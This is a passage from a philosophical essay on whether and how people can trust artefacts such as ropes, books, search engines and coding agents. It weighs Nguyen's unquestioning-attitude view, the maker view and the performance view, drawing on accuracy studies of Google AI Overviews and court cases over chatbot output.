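Nguyen's definition also applies to code review, though he does not discuss it. A developer who reads every line before accepting a change relies on the code once she builds on it, but she does not trust it, because she questions each change. A developer who has stopped reading, and would need a serious reason to start again, does trust it. This is true whether a colleague or a coding agent wrote the code. For Jones, it would matter whether the author had a will, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as granting one even to firms and government bodies.

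Developers do not trust all the code they leave unread. One who skips a review because the release is due tonight, and worries about it afterwards, is relying on the code without trusting it. Another who has never thought of reading the code trusts it if a small oddity would not bother her. If she would open the file at the first odd result, her attitude is closer to Nguyen's on a country path.

For Nguyen, someone can doubt a source in general and still trust it, as long as they do not question the particular things it delivers. He imagines Esi, a researcher who studies how memory fails and suspects that her own is no better than anyone else's. She still does not question her recollection of what she had for breakfast, so she trusts her memory. Similarly, Willison accepts simple endpoints from the agent without reading them, though he wonders in print whether he should. He trusts the agent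 with endpoints as long as this general worry does not lead him to go back and read a particular one.

Trust can depend as much on the circumstances as on the task. Kearns (2023), in *Contextual Trust*, describes lending a car to a friend who had just got his licence. After the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco, Kearns still trusted him to drive alone in the suburbs but not in the city. Kearns therefore adds context to the usual three-part account of trust, so that A trusts B to do X in context C. Similarly, a developer might skip reading an endpoint written by an agent for an internal tool, but read the same endpoint line by line in a hospital's records system.

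The advice to "trust but verify" is hard to follow if trust is an unquestioning attitude, because a developer who verifies every change by reading it is not trusting. She can follow the advice by checking an agent's work for a few months and then stopping, since Nguyen allows any amount of questioning before trust begins. She can also study how often the agent makes mistakes in general while accepting today's change without question. Kearns quotes the slogan "never trust, always verify" from computer security, where it describes networks that give a device minimal permissions until it passes strong checks. That slogan is at least consistent.

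Automated tests are a less obvious case. Suppose tests check every change, and the developer never questions code that passes them. She trusts the agent and the tests together, as a climber trusts a system made up of a rope, a belay device and the person holding the other end. She might not trust the agent without the tests.

Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, counts Nguyen among the philosophers who think that monitoring excludes trust, and argues that it can also build trust. In one of her examples, an experienced colleague shadows a new CIA recruit until the recruit has shown she is competent. Nguyen can accept this example, since Ilgner's practice falls work in much the same way. It is harder for him to accept the example of Alice, who stays with Sam after he has an affair and for a time monitors him in ways they have agreed on. Gordon thinks Alice may still trust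 Sam to some degree to come straight home, even while she checks that he does, because she is checking to restore their trust.

Alice seems to have lost the unquestioning attitude but kept some trust in Sam as a person, perhaps in his commitment to repairing the marriage. Nguyen could say that she still has a weak disposition not to question Sam, but if she checks every evening, she shows little sign of it.

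### Metaphor, habit and gullibility

The most common objection is that talk of trusting a rope is only metaphor. Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) compares it to the remark "My laptop loves to crash while I teach!", which nobody takes literally. Nguyen replies that "betrayed by the ground" sounds to him like an ordinary use of "betrayed", and suggests that it sounds odd to philosophers partly because most of them have led "pretty cushy lives". He also argues that even if this is a metaphor, people must choose it for a reason, which is that they are describing something stronger than reliance. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that the attitude exists, but a weaker one to someone who accepts the attitude and would rather not call it trust.

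The philosopher Jonathan Tallant also rejects the metaphor reading and argues that people really do trust inanimate objects, such as a ladder to hold their weight. But according to Viehoff, Tallant thinks this trust is a mistake, because people credit the object with abilities that only agents have. If so, Tallant supports Nguyen's claim that people trust objects, but not the claim that such trust makes sense.

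Someone might also object that Nguyen has only described a habit, since people stop thinking about anything that has worked often enough. He does not address this objection directly, but his account suggests an answer. A habit of not checking is not trust if it gives way at the slightest doubt, though habit can still explain how trust develops, as it does for Ilgner's climbers. This answer only partly succeeds, because deep habits also resist interruption and it is not obvious how trust differs from them. Nguyen may not see this as a problem, since he regards his toddler's behavior as a paradigm of trust. The child eats whatever his father hands him, without having any reasons or crediting him with goodwill.

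The third worry is that if trust means not questioning, a gullible person seems to be very good at trusting. Nguyen agrees that gullible people trust, but says they do so too readily. He extends gullibility from believing whatever others say to eagerly making any new technology part of one's life without considering how it will change one. The owner of a fitness tracker, for instance, can gradually let its measurements define what counts as being fit.

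Google Search is his main example. People who trust it let its ranking direct their attention almost as if it were part of their own thinking. Google keeps changing how the ranking works, so part of how they find things out can change without their knowledge. Google also builds Search from modules by thousands of researchers and institutions, and those modules use further modules, so users have little idea whom or what they are trusting. A developer who no longer reads the code an agent writes is in a similar position when the company behind the agent updates the model.

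Nguyen does not recommend questioning everything, because "the price of eternal vigilance is mental exhaustion". He compares trust to an open border, which is both efficient and dangerous because nobody is checking. Drawing on Charles Perrow's work on accidents, he adds that a computer system that puts a number from another system straight into its own calculations is very efficient, but an error in one can spread quickly through both.

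Coliva argues that we have to trust first, because children could not otherwise learn a language or any way of checking what people tell them. She considers people gullible when they go on trusting someone or something and culpably ignore signs that it is untrustworthy, whereas Nguyen considers them gullible when they start trusting too easily. Nguyen's account fits new software better, since a security hole may give no sign until it is too late. But Coliva also allows for caution at the start when much is at stake. She says parents choosing a babysitter for a one-year-old may sensibly begin by neither trusting nor distrusting the candidate and look at references first.

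### Viehoff's four tests

Nguyen says he cares more about the attitude than about the word. Viehoff asks what the word should mean and argues that this is partly a matter of choice. This approach, called conceptual engineering, involves considering which meaning would serve people best as well as which meaning a word already has. Astronomers made such a choice in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Viehoff thinks the question is pressing for "trust" because people now apply the word to things like search algorithms and self-driving cars, whose abilities are hard to judge.

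Viehoff tests concepts of trust against four requirements that most philosophers on both sides accept. A concept of trust should separate trust from mere reliance, help explain why people act and cooperate as they do, fit what people feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. Viehoff treats these requirements as provisional and open to revision once work on the concept begins.

Both views separate trust from reliance, but they classify some cases differently. If Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his walk without questioning it, they trusted him on Nguyen's view but merely relied on him on the person-only view. Viehoff thinks both distinctions are useful. The person-only view picks out people who may be moved to help because we depend on them, while Nguyen's picks out where we have stopped questioning what we rely on. The person-only view seems better for Kant, who owed his neighbours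 nothing. Nguyen's is better for a phone or a compiler, which works the same whether or not anyone depends on it.

The person-only view explains cooperation well, since people often do what others expect of them because they want to keep a commitment or deserve someone's confidence. Nguyen's view explains less about why the other person cooperates, but it does explain how people can settle on a plan without constantly monitoring one another and how they get more done with tools. Viehoff finds neither view clearly better.

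The emotional test ought to favour the person-only view, because betrayal seems to need a betrayer with motives. Viehoff points out that ordinary trust often fails without anyone feeling betrayed. A lecturer whose student misses an online meeting is slightly annoyed, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert may be horrified. Viehoff concludes that trust requires only an unpleasant surprise when it fails, which an object can also cause. This makes the test too easy to pass. A late frost can badly surprise a farmer, but Nguyen does not think that farmers trust the weather. If the test requires feeling wronged, the person-only view does better.

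The two views are more evenly matched on distrust. Hawley ties distrust to commitments, while Nguyen takes it to mean actively questioning whether someone or something will do its job. Viehoff adds that such distrust can lead a person to avoid relying on a thing, to monitor it constantly or, if she can do neither, to feel anxious. Both views allow that a person may neither trust nor distrust something.

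Viehoff concludes that neither view is better overall, and that the choice between them would not matter if everybody used the same one and knew what they meant by it. In practice people mix the two, and critics such as Mark Ryan and Pepijn Al fear that talk of trusting AI then shifts blame away from companies. Viehoff doubts that many people are confused in this way, and cites research in which people willing to call AI trustworthy were no more likely to give it full moral responsibility.

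Viehoff also thinks that restricting trust to people has a drawback. It would mean that nobody can distrust an AI system either, so a wary user could only decline to rely on it. Viehoff believes that people need to be able to distrust technology that is hard to understand and that large companies more or less force on them. This need may matter more than the risk that talk of trustworthy AI makes some people gullible, although Viehoff accepts that which matters more depends partly on facts nobody yet has.

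Defenders of the person-only view can weaken the argument by saying that what users distrust is the company. But an honest and careful company can still release a system that users need to monitor, and "distrust" is a natural word for the attitude they should take towards that system. Viehoff leans towards a compromise by the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a doctor can trust a diagnostic system by giving it discretion over something that matters and expecting it to serve its purpose. If it fails, she blames its designers.

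## The view that trusting a book, a search engine or a program means trusting its makers

In Nickel's compromise, the doctor blames the designers when her diagnostic system fails. Defenders of the maker view think her blame shows that she trusted the designers. If a user has grounds to reproach the people behind an artefact, they say, her trust was in those people. They agree with the person-only view that we can trust only people and groups, but they count much less of our dependence on things as mere reliance.

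### What users may expect of designers

Sanford Goldberg's *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* defends the view that relying on another person for knowledge involves something distinctive that is missing when we rely on an instrument. Goldberg starts from the idea that someone who tells you the time makes something like a promise that she has it right, and you can hold her to it, while a clock makes no such promise.

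People who read clocks still depend on other people. Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, traces this dependence to the social practices through which people design, make and use instruments. The norms of these practices require instruments to be reliable and easy to interpret, so users acquire normative expectations of the designers and manufacturers. These concern what someone owes you, which may differ from what you think will happen. Dixon (2025), in *Towards informational social epistemology*, gives the example of doctors, whom we expect to know the best practice in their field. A patient may predict that an exhausted junior doctor won't know it and still be entitled to complain if he doesn't.

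On this account, a shopper can have good reason to believe the reading on a thermometer she has never tested, because she knows how people generally make and sell thermometers. Goldberg compares this to knowing that used-car salespeople are unreliable and people giving directions are reliable. The shopper's evidence is about the general practice, so she doesn't need to know who made this thermometer.

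Goldberg holds that whether a belief based on a faulty instrument is justified depends on whether the fault reflects a failure to meet an expectation the user was entitled to have. Suppose that two thermometers give the same wrong reading, one because its manufacturer skipped the calibration and the other because of a freak fault that no careful manufacturer would have caught. Goldberg accepts the surprising consequence that the first reader's belief would be unjustified and the second's justified, even though both readers have the same evidence. It seems more natural to say that both beliefs were justified and that the first manufacturer wronged its user. But Goldberg's main point still holds, since only the first reader has someone to reproach.

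Nguyen takes the proposal to mean that his sense of betrayal when his iPhone fails is really directed at the company that made it. For most modern products, naming only the company is a simplification. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by arguing that to trust an artefact is to trust its designers, who belong to a network that includes developers, producers and regulators. For an AI system, the network also includes whoever produced the information it uses. Caltagirone and colleagues want regulators' definition of trustworthy AI to cover all these people as well as the machine. They also argue that trust in institutions does not carry over to machines, because an institution consists of people and a machine only has people behind it.

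In *Foundation models for research*, Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) take a similar position on the large models that scientists use to predict protein structures or find new materials. They apply "trust" to people and organisations and "reliance" to the models, so that it stays clear who is responsible. They also show how large the network of trust and reliance can get. Such a model is trained on experiments by scientists who trusted one another and relied on their instruments, and its developers had to decide which results to include. Outsiders may be unable to examine those decisions. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, six months before releasing its code.

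The network version describes modern products better, but it makes blame harder to assign. If a hundred people each did a small part of the work, a user may know that somebody let her down but not know who.

### What the makers of a book check

Books have had several makers for centuries, and the division of labour between them is fairly settled. The author does the research and usually promises in the contract that the work is original and does not libel anyone. An editor reads for structure and argument and may question a claim that looks wrong, but seldom checks the source. A copy-editor corrects the language and notices when a date on page 40 conflicts with one on page 200. If the book makes accusations, a lawyer may read it. University presses also send manuscripts to referees, specialists who judge whether the evidence on the page supports the conclusions but rarely visit the archive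 or repeat the analysis. Most books for general readers have no referees, and if anyone checks the facts line by line, the author has often paid for it.

This view can miss that one maker of a book may be relying on another, as happened with Naomi Wolf's *Outrages* (2019), on the treatment of gay men in Victorian Britain. Wolf had taken "death recorded" in court records to mean that a man had been executed. In a BBC radio interview, the broadcaster Matthew Sweet pointed out that judges used the phrase for prisoners they did not intend to hang. Wolf's American publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said it relied on authors for the integrity of their research, and later cancelled the American edition.

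A reader whom the book misled can blame Wolf, who made the claim and had the records. The case against the publisher is weaker, because the publisher never agreed to check court records. It would be stronger against a university press that advertised peer review and skipped it. The copy-editor was not responsible for the history. Trusting a book therefore involves trusting different people for different things.

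American law draws a similar line. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. It contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products whose makers are liable for defects. The judges suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also count as a product.

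### Hardwig on experts who depend on one another

Even the most careful author has not checked everything in her book. John Hardwig's 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence* centres on this point, using the example of a physics article with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, because it took several kinds of expertise and more years of work than fit in one career. Many would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the article.

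Hardwig argues that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think someone else has it. Otherwise most of what scientists believe would be irrational. But each author had only part of the evidence for the physics article's result. Hardwig sees three ways to describe this. Each physicist may know the result partly through evidence that only others have, the group may know it although no member does, or nobody may know it. The last seems absurd, and accepting either of the others means giving up the ideal of a person who knows only what she has verified for herself.

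In 1991 Hardwig concluded that "those who do not trust cannot know", a line Bruynseels and colleagues quote. Referees and repeated experiments catch mistakes and fraud in science, but Hardwig argued that these safeguards reduce the need for trust without removing it. Scientists repeat few experiments exactly, and others still have to take the word of referees and replicators.

This supports the maker view by explaining why a reader's trust extends past the author to people she will never know by name. It also shows that the view must define "maker" broadly. If a textbook repeats a false result from a respected laboratory, its author has made no mistake that a reasonable colleague would have avoided. The reader can then blame the laboratory if it was careless or dishonest. If it was neither, the result was wrong but nobody let her down.

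### A list of links and a written answer

A search company does not vouch for pages by including them in a ranked list. Someone who searches Google for evidence that the moon landings were faked will get pages saying they were. The reader can blame whoever wrote a page if it is false, and the search company for other faults, such as burying a good page or selling a high position without saying so. She may also expect more of the company on some subjects than on others. Google applies especially strict criteria to health searches and ranks academic and government sites above commercial ones, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026).

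Google now puts an AI Overview, a short answer written by its Gemini model, above many of these lists. The answer does make claims, or at least consists of sentences that are true or false. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes this as a change in editorial control. Google used to choose which sources to show and users chose which to believe, whereas an Overview gives users a single text with links.

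Xu and colleagues report that Google describes Overviews as showing information "backed up by top web results". The Decoder notes that Google also prints a warning under every answer that AI responses may include mistakes. Google thus invites users to rely on the answers while warning them not to rely on them too much. Goldberg's account does not settle which statement should count for more in deciding what users may expect. A general warning seems too weak to cancel a specific assurance, because it applies equally to every answer and doesn't help users identify the bad ones.

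### How accurate the written answers are

In the most recent measurement, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI built from realistic health conversations. For each question, doctors had listed points that a good answer should include and errors it should avoid. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded them against the doctors' lists. On a sample of 3,000 examples, its grades had matched doctors' grades slightly more closely than the doctors' grades matched one another's.

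The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Answers also lost points for leaving something out, so these scores do not mean that almost half of the content was false. The questions were also long for a search box, with a median of 31 words, and the doctors had written their lists with a conversation in mind. More worryingly, where the doctors had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the Overviews contained it.

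The researchers also used a separate program, HallOumi, to compare statements with the pages cited for them. After correcting for its errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave. Overviews without citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), though the grouping by risk was the researchers' own.

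Answers to simple factual questions do much better. The AI company Oumi, which makes HallOumi, tested Overviews for the New York Times on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The Overviews contained the right answer 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, The Decoder reports, the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%. By Oumi's count, 39% of the later Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

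The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who said the study had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another, and because its benchmark was old, full of errors and unlike what people search for. Oumi replied that its staff had checked samples of the grading by hand, and that Gemini models' accuracy differs by no more than about 3% on Google's own corrected version of the benchmark. This is a good answer to the objection about errors, but it doesn't address whether the benchmark reflects what people search for.

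Xu and colleagues avoided that problem by running 55,393 trending Google searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and the text that the researchers could retrieve did not address the other 7.0%. They checked only whether the pages supported the claims, so the 11.0% figure does not directly measure how many were true.

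The share of unsupported claims therefore ranges from about one in nine to more than two in five. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Oumi compared each Overview only with the exact passages its links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the text of the whole page. Agnoli and colleagues asked long medical questions and scored complete statements, which can fail because of a single detail.

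In the studies of health questions and trending searches, Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how accurate an Overview was and how well its citations supported it, and Xu and colleagues found that credible sources did little to ensure that the Overview reported them faithfully. A reader who sees a link to a respected hospital therefore learns little about whether the sentence beside it is right. The people who wrote the cited pages about head injuries never said to keep the child awake, so the parent can blame only Google for that advice.

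### Testimony, an instrument reading or something else

Philosophers disagree about whether an Overview is testimony or more like an instrument reading, and about what a reader needs before she may believe it. The parent can complain that Google told her something false if the Overview is testimony, or that Google supplied a poor instrument if it is more like a reading.

Most definitions of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate. Testimony gives readers certain rights, though philosophers have long disagreed about their extent. Thomas Reid thought we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it, while David Hume thought we need evidence that speakers like them are reliable. On either view, a reader who is challenged can refer the challenge to the speaker. If AI output were testimony, a follower of Reid could believe an AI Overview by default.

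The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* denies that AI output gives readers any such right. It argues that someone who asserts a thing stakes some reputation on it and accepts further questions, and that nobody does this for a language model's text. When a person shares such text as though someone had written it, readers can't hold anyone accountable for what it says. The post adds that if she investigated the claims herself, she could write something better in her own words. The argument would hold even if models turned out to have minds, because the text would still not be the testimony of the person who posted it.

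Treating the output as an instrument reading demands more of the reader, because she then needs reason to think the instrument is reliable for readings of this kind. On Goldberg's account, a settled practice of making and testing such instruments can give her that reason. Such a practice has existed for centuries for thermometers, but not for chatbots. Ernest Sosa holds that testimony and instruments justify belief in the same way, through their reliability. If he is right, it matters less whether the output counts as testimony or as an instrument reading. Duede, who writes about deep learning in science, argues that neither description works. In his view, past successes alone do not justify belief in a model's reliability, and scientists cannot simply apply to models the justification they have for trusting instruments or human experts. On this view, a scientist who relies on a model needs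 a kind of justification that philosophers have yet to describe fully.

Other philosophers have changed the concepts to make room for AI. Ori Freiman coined "AI-testimony" for output that states or implies a proposition, that no human directly helped produce, and that strikes its audience much as human testimony does. Rico Hauswald widened the idea of an epistemic authority, someone whose greater knowledge gives others reason to defer, to cover anything that indicates the truth strongly enough. On his view, a reader may defer to a machine that meets this standard even if its output has no speaker.

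*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell's 2026 master's thesis, rejects both approaches. Hauswald's definition would make a tree's rings an authority on its age. Freiman's may exclude an obvious case of AI-testimony because a human selected the output. In this case, a student generates several essays and submits one, and the professor recognises it as a machine's work but learns something about Soviet media from it. Bell's larger complaint is that a new label does not tell anyone when to believe the output.

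Bell proposes that philosophers treat an AI system *as if* it were a testifier, without claiming that it is one, and see which conclusions about human testifiers carry over. The method comes from Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. A conclusion carries over if the person and the machine share the features it depends on and no known difference between them interferes. For example, a layperson choosing between two human experts looks at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. These help show who is likely to be right, so they should also help in choosing between two AI systems.

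Amber Ross's work on opaque AI, systems whose workings users cannot follow, is Bell's main example. Hardwig thought laypeople could defer to an expert only if they had not done the reasoning themselves, could not do it, and could not assess the evidence. Ross adapts these into minimum conditions for deferring to an opaque system: neither people nor more transparent systems have done the task on the same scale, no transparent system could practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque system in the time available. Bell shows that a condition saying only that nobody had done the task before would excuse people from checking something they could easily have checked.

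An Overview meets Ross's first condition only if its task is answering enormous numbers of questions at once. If its task is answering one common question about a child's head, health services have already answered it on pages the parent can open. Ross's conditions therefore give the parent little reason to defer to the Overview, however good it is on average.

Bell's method is sensible, but the analogy with experts is weaker than Bell allows. Bell says that whether to defer to an expert does not seem to depend on the expert's intentions or ability to take part in relations of trust. Hardwig thought it did. He held that a scientist's word was worth taking only if she was competent, truthful, conscientious and honest with herself about the limits of her knowledge. A language model might do as well as an honest expert, but something other than honesty has to keep its answers right. At present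 the people who train and test the model do most of this, so the question of whether to trust its makers remains. Bell concedes that the method does not directly settle what a model must be like inside for its output to justify belief.

### Who has had to answer for wrong output

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for machine output before philosophers have classified it. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot's answer was that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the answer linked to a page saying that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

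In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over information from its website's chatbot, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The decision depended on Air Canada having offered the chatbot to customers as a source of information about its fares, not on who had built it.

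The English High Court's *Ayinde* ruling of June 2025 held lawyers who use AI for research responsible for checking the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The ruling covered two cases in which lawyers had cited nonexistent judgments to courts. In one, a barrister had cited five invented cases in a housing claim. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities cited were invented, and the solicitor had relied on research the client did with AI tools. The judges compared the duty to check with a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee or for something found in an internet search. They referred the lawyers to their professional regulators, and the companies that made the tools were not parties to either case.

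In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over false output from ChatGPT and lost. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely described the suit as accusing Walters of embezzlement. The journalist soon found the error and published nothing. The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings about errors, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor damage.

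Three decisions from three legal systems do not establish a general rule. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) describe the responsibilities of AI developers towards users as unclear, with a patchwork of international agreements, national regulations, voluntary principles and the companies' own terms of use. Still, the cases fit the maker view's claim that people are answerable for a machine's output better than its claim that those people are the makers. Air Canada and the English lawyers were held responsible because they had presented the output to someone who was entitled to rely on them. They did not need to have made the model to be held responsible, and in OpenAI's case having made it was not enough. If this is the right way to assign blame, the person to trust is whoever vouches for a result, who may not be the machine's designer, and for Willison's endpoint that person is Willison.

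### Trained models and old ropes

Nguyen has two objections to explaining trust in objects as trust in their makers. One is that the makers of many artefacts can no longer understand or control them. The companies that train large models cannot say in detail how a model produced a particular answer, and social networks have developed in ways nobody at the companies running them intended. It seems strange to trust Google's engineers to get an answer right when they have no idea what the answer will be.

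Goldberg's account can meet much of this objection, because a maker can owe users things that do not require understanding how the product works. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some 70 years before anyone explained how it worked, but its manufacturers could still be held responsible for making it pure, testing it and warning about its dangers. Google likewise cannot predict each Overview, but it decides which searches get one, and says it withholds them on some sensitive or dangerous topics. Users can hold it responsible for making that decision well. Goldberg also thinks users are entitled to hear about innovations that affect how they use an instrument. The change of model seems to be such an innovation, because it made Overviews more often correct but less often verifiable from their links.

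On this reply, the maker view explains a reader's trust in the company's care but not her confidence in a particular answer. Even if a company has tested its model properly, warned users honestly and chosen carefully where to deploy it, some answers will still be wrong. A reader who gets one of them has been unlucky, but no one has let her down.

Dixon would instead hold the technology itself accountable. Search engines and algorithms affect what people know, so Dixon regards them as artificial epistemic agents. They are not responsible, because they have no intentions, but people can evaluate them against the standards we apply to other sources and improve them when they fall short. This is good advice about testing, but people have to do the evaluating and improving. A company could also call its program "accountable", much as Air Canada seems to have called its chatbot a "separate legal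 entity", and the customer would have nobody to collect from.

Nguyen's other objection uses the example of an old climbing rope. The manufacturer may have been honest and the rope excellent when new, but a climber deciding whether to trust it now wants to know its condition after years of falls and sunlight, which she cannot learn from the manufacturer's intentions.

Goldberg's discussion of Bertrand Russell's stopped clock suggests a reply. In the example, someone looks at the clock and happens to read the right time. Goldberg points out that we may be entitled to expect people to wind their clocks and notice when they stop. If so, the practice that supports our trust includes maintenance as well as manufacture. A climbing centre that lends out ropes owes it to its customers to retire the worn ones, and a customer who trusts an old rope there is trusting the staff.

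The reply fails for a climber who owns her rope. She was supposed to maintain it herself, and saying that she is trusting herself would be strained. The reply also fails for the ground, which nobody made or maintains. So the maker view explains trust in things that other people have undertaken to make or look after, and Nguyen's account is still needed for the rest.

Plenty of software is more like the privately owned rope than the climbing centre's. A library that was safe five years ago may not be safe now, because attackers find new holes in it and the systems around it change. Many free libraries are licensed "as is", without any warranty, so a company that builds on one has usually taken over the maintenance, whether it realises this or not. If Willison published the SPARQL extension that Claude Code wrote for him and said that it worked, he would be vouching for code he had not reviewed.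 Users could reproach him if it failed, but they would be in the same position as the climber with her old rope, who can learn more from its age, its wear and the falls it has held than from its maker's reputation.

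## The view that trust is a justified expectation of good performance

On the performance view, a climber trusts an old rope if she expects it to hold her next fall and has good evidence for this from its age, its wear and the falls it has already held. People can trust a colleague, a company, a compiler or a language model in the same sense. Goodwill, promises and a maker's care matter only so far as they help predict how well the person or thing will perform.

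### Trust as an estimate of risk

Karen Jones calls theories of this kind "risk-assessment views". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that we trust people whenever we think the risk of relying on them is low, and that people are trustworthy if they are willing to do what we trust them to do, whatever their motive. *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* describes how such a theory would apply to machines. A person would trust an artificial agent to degree m if she were willing to risk using it because she expected it to do what she needs with probability m.

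This definition combines an expectation with a willingness to act on it, and people can have one without the other. Someone may use a route planner that she expects to be right nine times in ten, but refuse a parachute that she expects to open just as often. *Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, separates the two by treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation "characterised by uncertainty and vulnerability". *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), quotes this definition as one of the most cited in research on AI.

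Trust in this sense makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. A developer may trust a coding agent but not use it because her employer forbids it. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. They also cite a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. Surveys of trust in AI are therefore poor predictors of whether people will rely on its output.

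The reference to a person's goals keeps the view from counting every confident expectation as trust. I may be certain that a swindler will cheat me, but I don't trust him to do it, because being cheated is not one of my goals.

Lee and See also wanted trust to be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do. This gives the performance view a standard for correct trust. If a developer expects an agent to produce one bad endpoint in a thousand and it produces one in fifty, she trusts it too much, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. To apply the standard, she needs evidence of how often the agent fails, and for a language model she has to get that evidence without understanding how the model arrives at its answers.

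### Believing a result whose steps nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, distinguish two ways this can happen. She may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer produces and discards them too fast, or she may have access but be unable to check them all in a finite time.

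Their example of a process that is not opaque is a tiny program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who knows the processor's circuits and can justify every step. Nobody could do this for most processes in computational science, given human limits of time and memory. Humphreys calls such processes essentially opaque.

Generated code may be opaque only in how it was written. Willison cannot follow how a model composes an endpoint, but he could read the endpoint's code, which is short. With the SPARQL extension, he cannot feasibly review the code either.

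Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can be justified in believing the output of a large simulation even if the simulation is opaque, meaning that nobody can survey its steps, as long as it is a reliable process. They use process reliabilism, a theory Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, which holds roughly that a belief is justified if the process that formed it generally produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a bus coming, for example, is justified in believing it is there, although she could not explain how her visual system works. Durán and Formanek therefore reject the sceptical premise that a person is justified in believing a result only if she can survey the steps behind it.

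Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Scientists can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can vary the model's assumptions and check whether the result holds (robustness analysis). They can look at the history of earlier successes and failures. They can also draw on expert knowledge of the field. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the list to algorithms in general and includes formal methods and the research culture in which people build the algorithms.

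These sources matter because strict reliabilism sets too low a standard for someone deciding what to rely on. Suppose two developers each pick an untested agent at random, and only one of the agents happens to be reliable. On the strict theory, the developer with the reliable agent has justified beliefs about her code and the other doesn't, although neither has the evidence of reliability that the performance view requires.

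Julian Newman considers opacity a symptom of bad engineering, since people can understand well-built software one module at a time. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides things deliberately. A programmer should be able to call a module without knowing how it works inside, which is why Willison could use the image resizer after reading only its documentation.

### Whether a good record is enough

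Many users have only one of the four sources, the record of past results. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that people can trust a system without being able to explain it. Some kinds of trust plausibly require an explanation. If trusting a cat sitter means believing that she acts from goodwill, I need some idea of why she acts as she does. But Baron thinks it is a mistake to trust AI in these ways, because AI lacks the mental life they presuppose. The other kinds, such as Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, are appropriate for AI and do not require an explanation.

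In *AI, reliability and trust* (Philosopher's Zone, 2025), Baron imagined finding an alien device in a field that is very good at recommending recipes. Nobody can explain how it works, even in principle, but after enough good recommendations it seems reasonable to rely on it. Similarly, a hospital can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy without examining how it works, by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have, and can repeat the comparison in other countries.

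Ning Fan replied that opacity makes these systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sides with Baron, whose case Robertson considers stronger than Fan allows. On Robertson's account, Baron claims that we can appropriately trust an unexplainable system "given a sound inductive basis". The claim depends mostly on that condition. The recipe device is an easy case, because its owner notices a bad dinner as soon as she tastes it and loses little by it. If she started using the device to identify safe wild mushrooms, months of good dinners would be a poor reason to rely on its answers.

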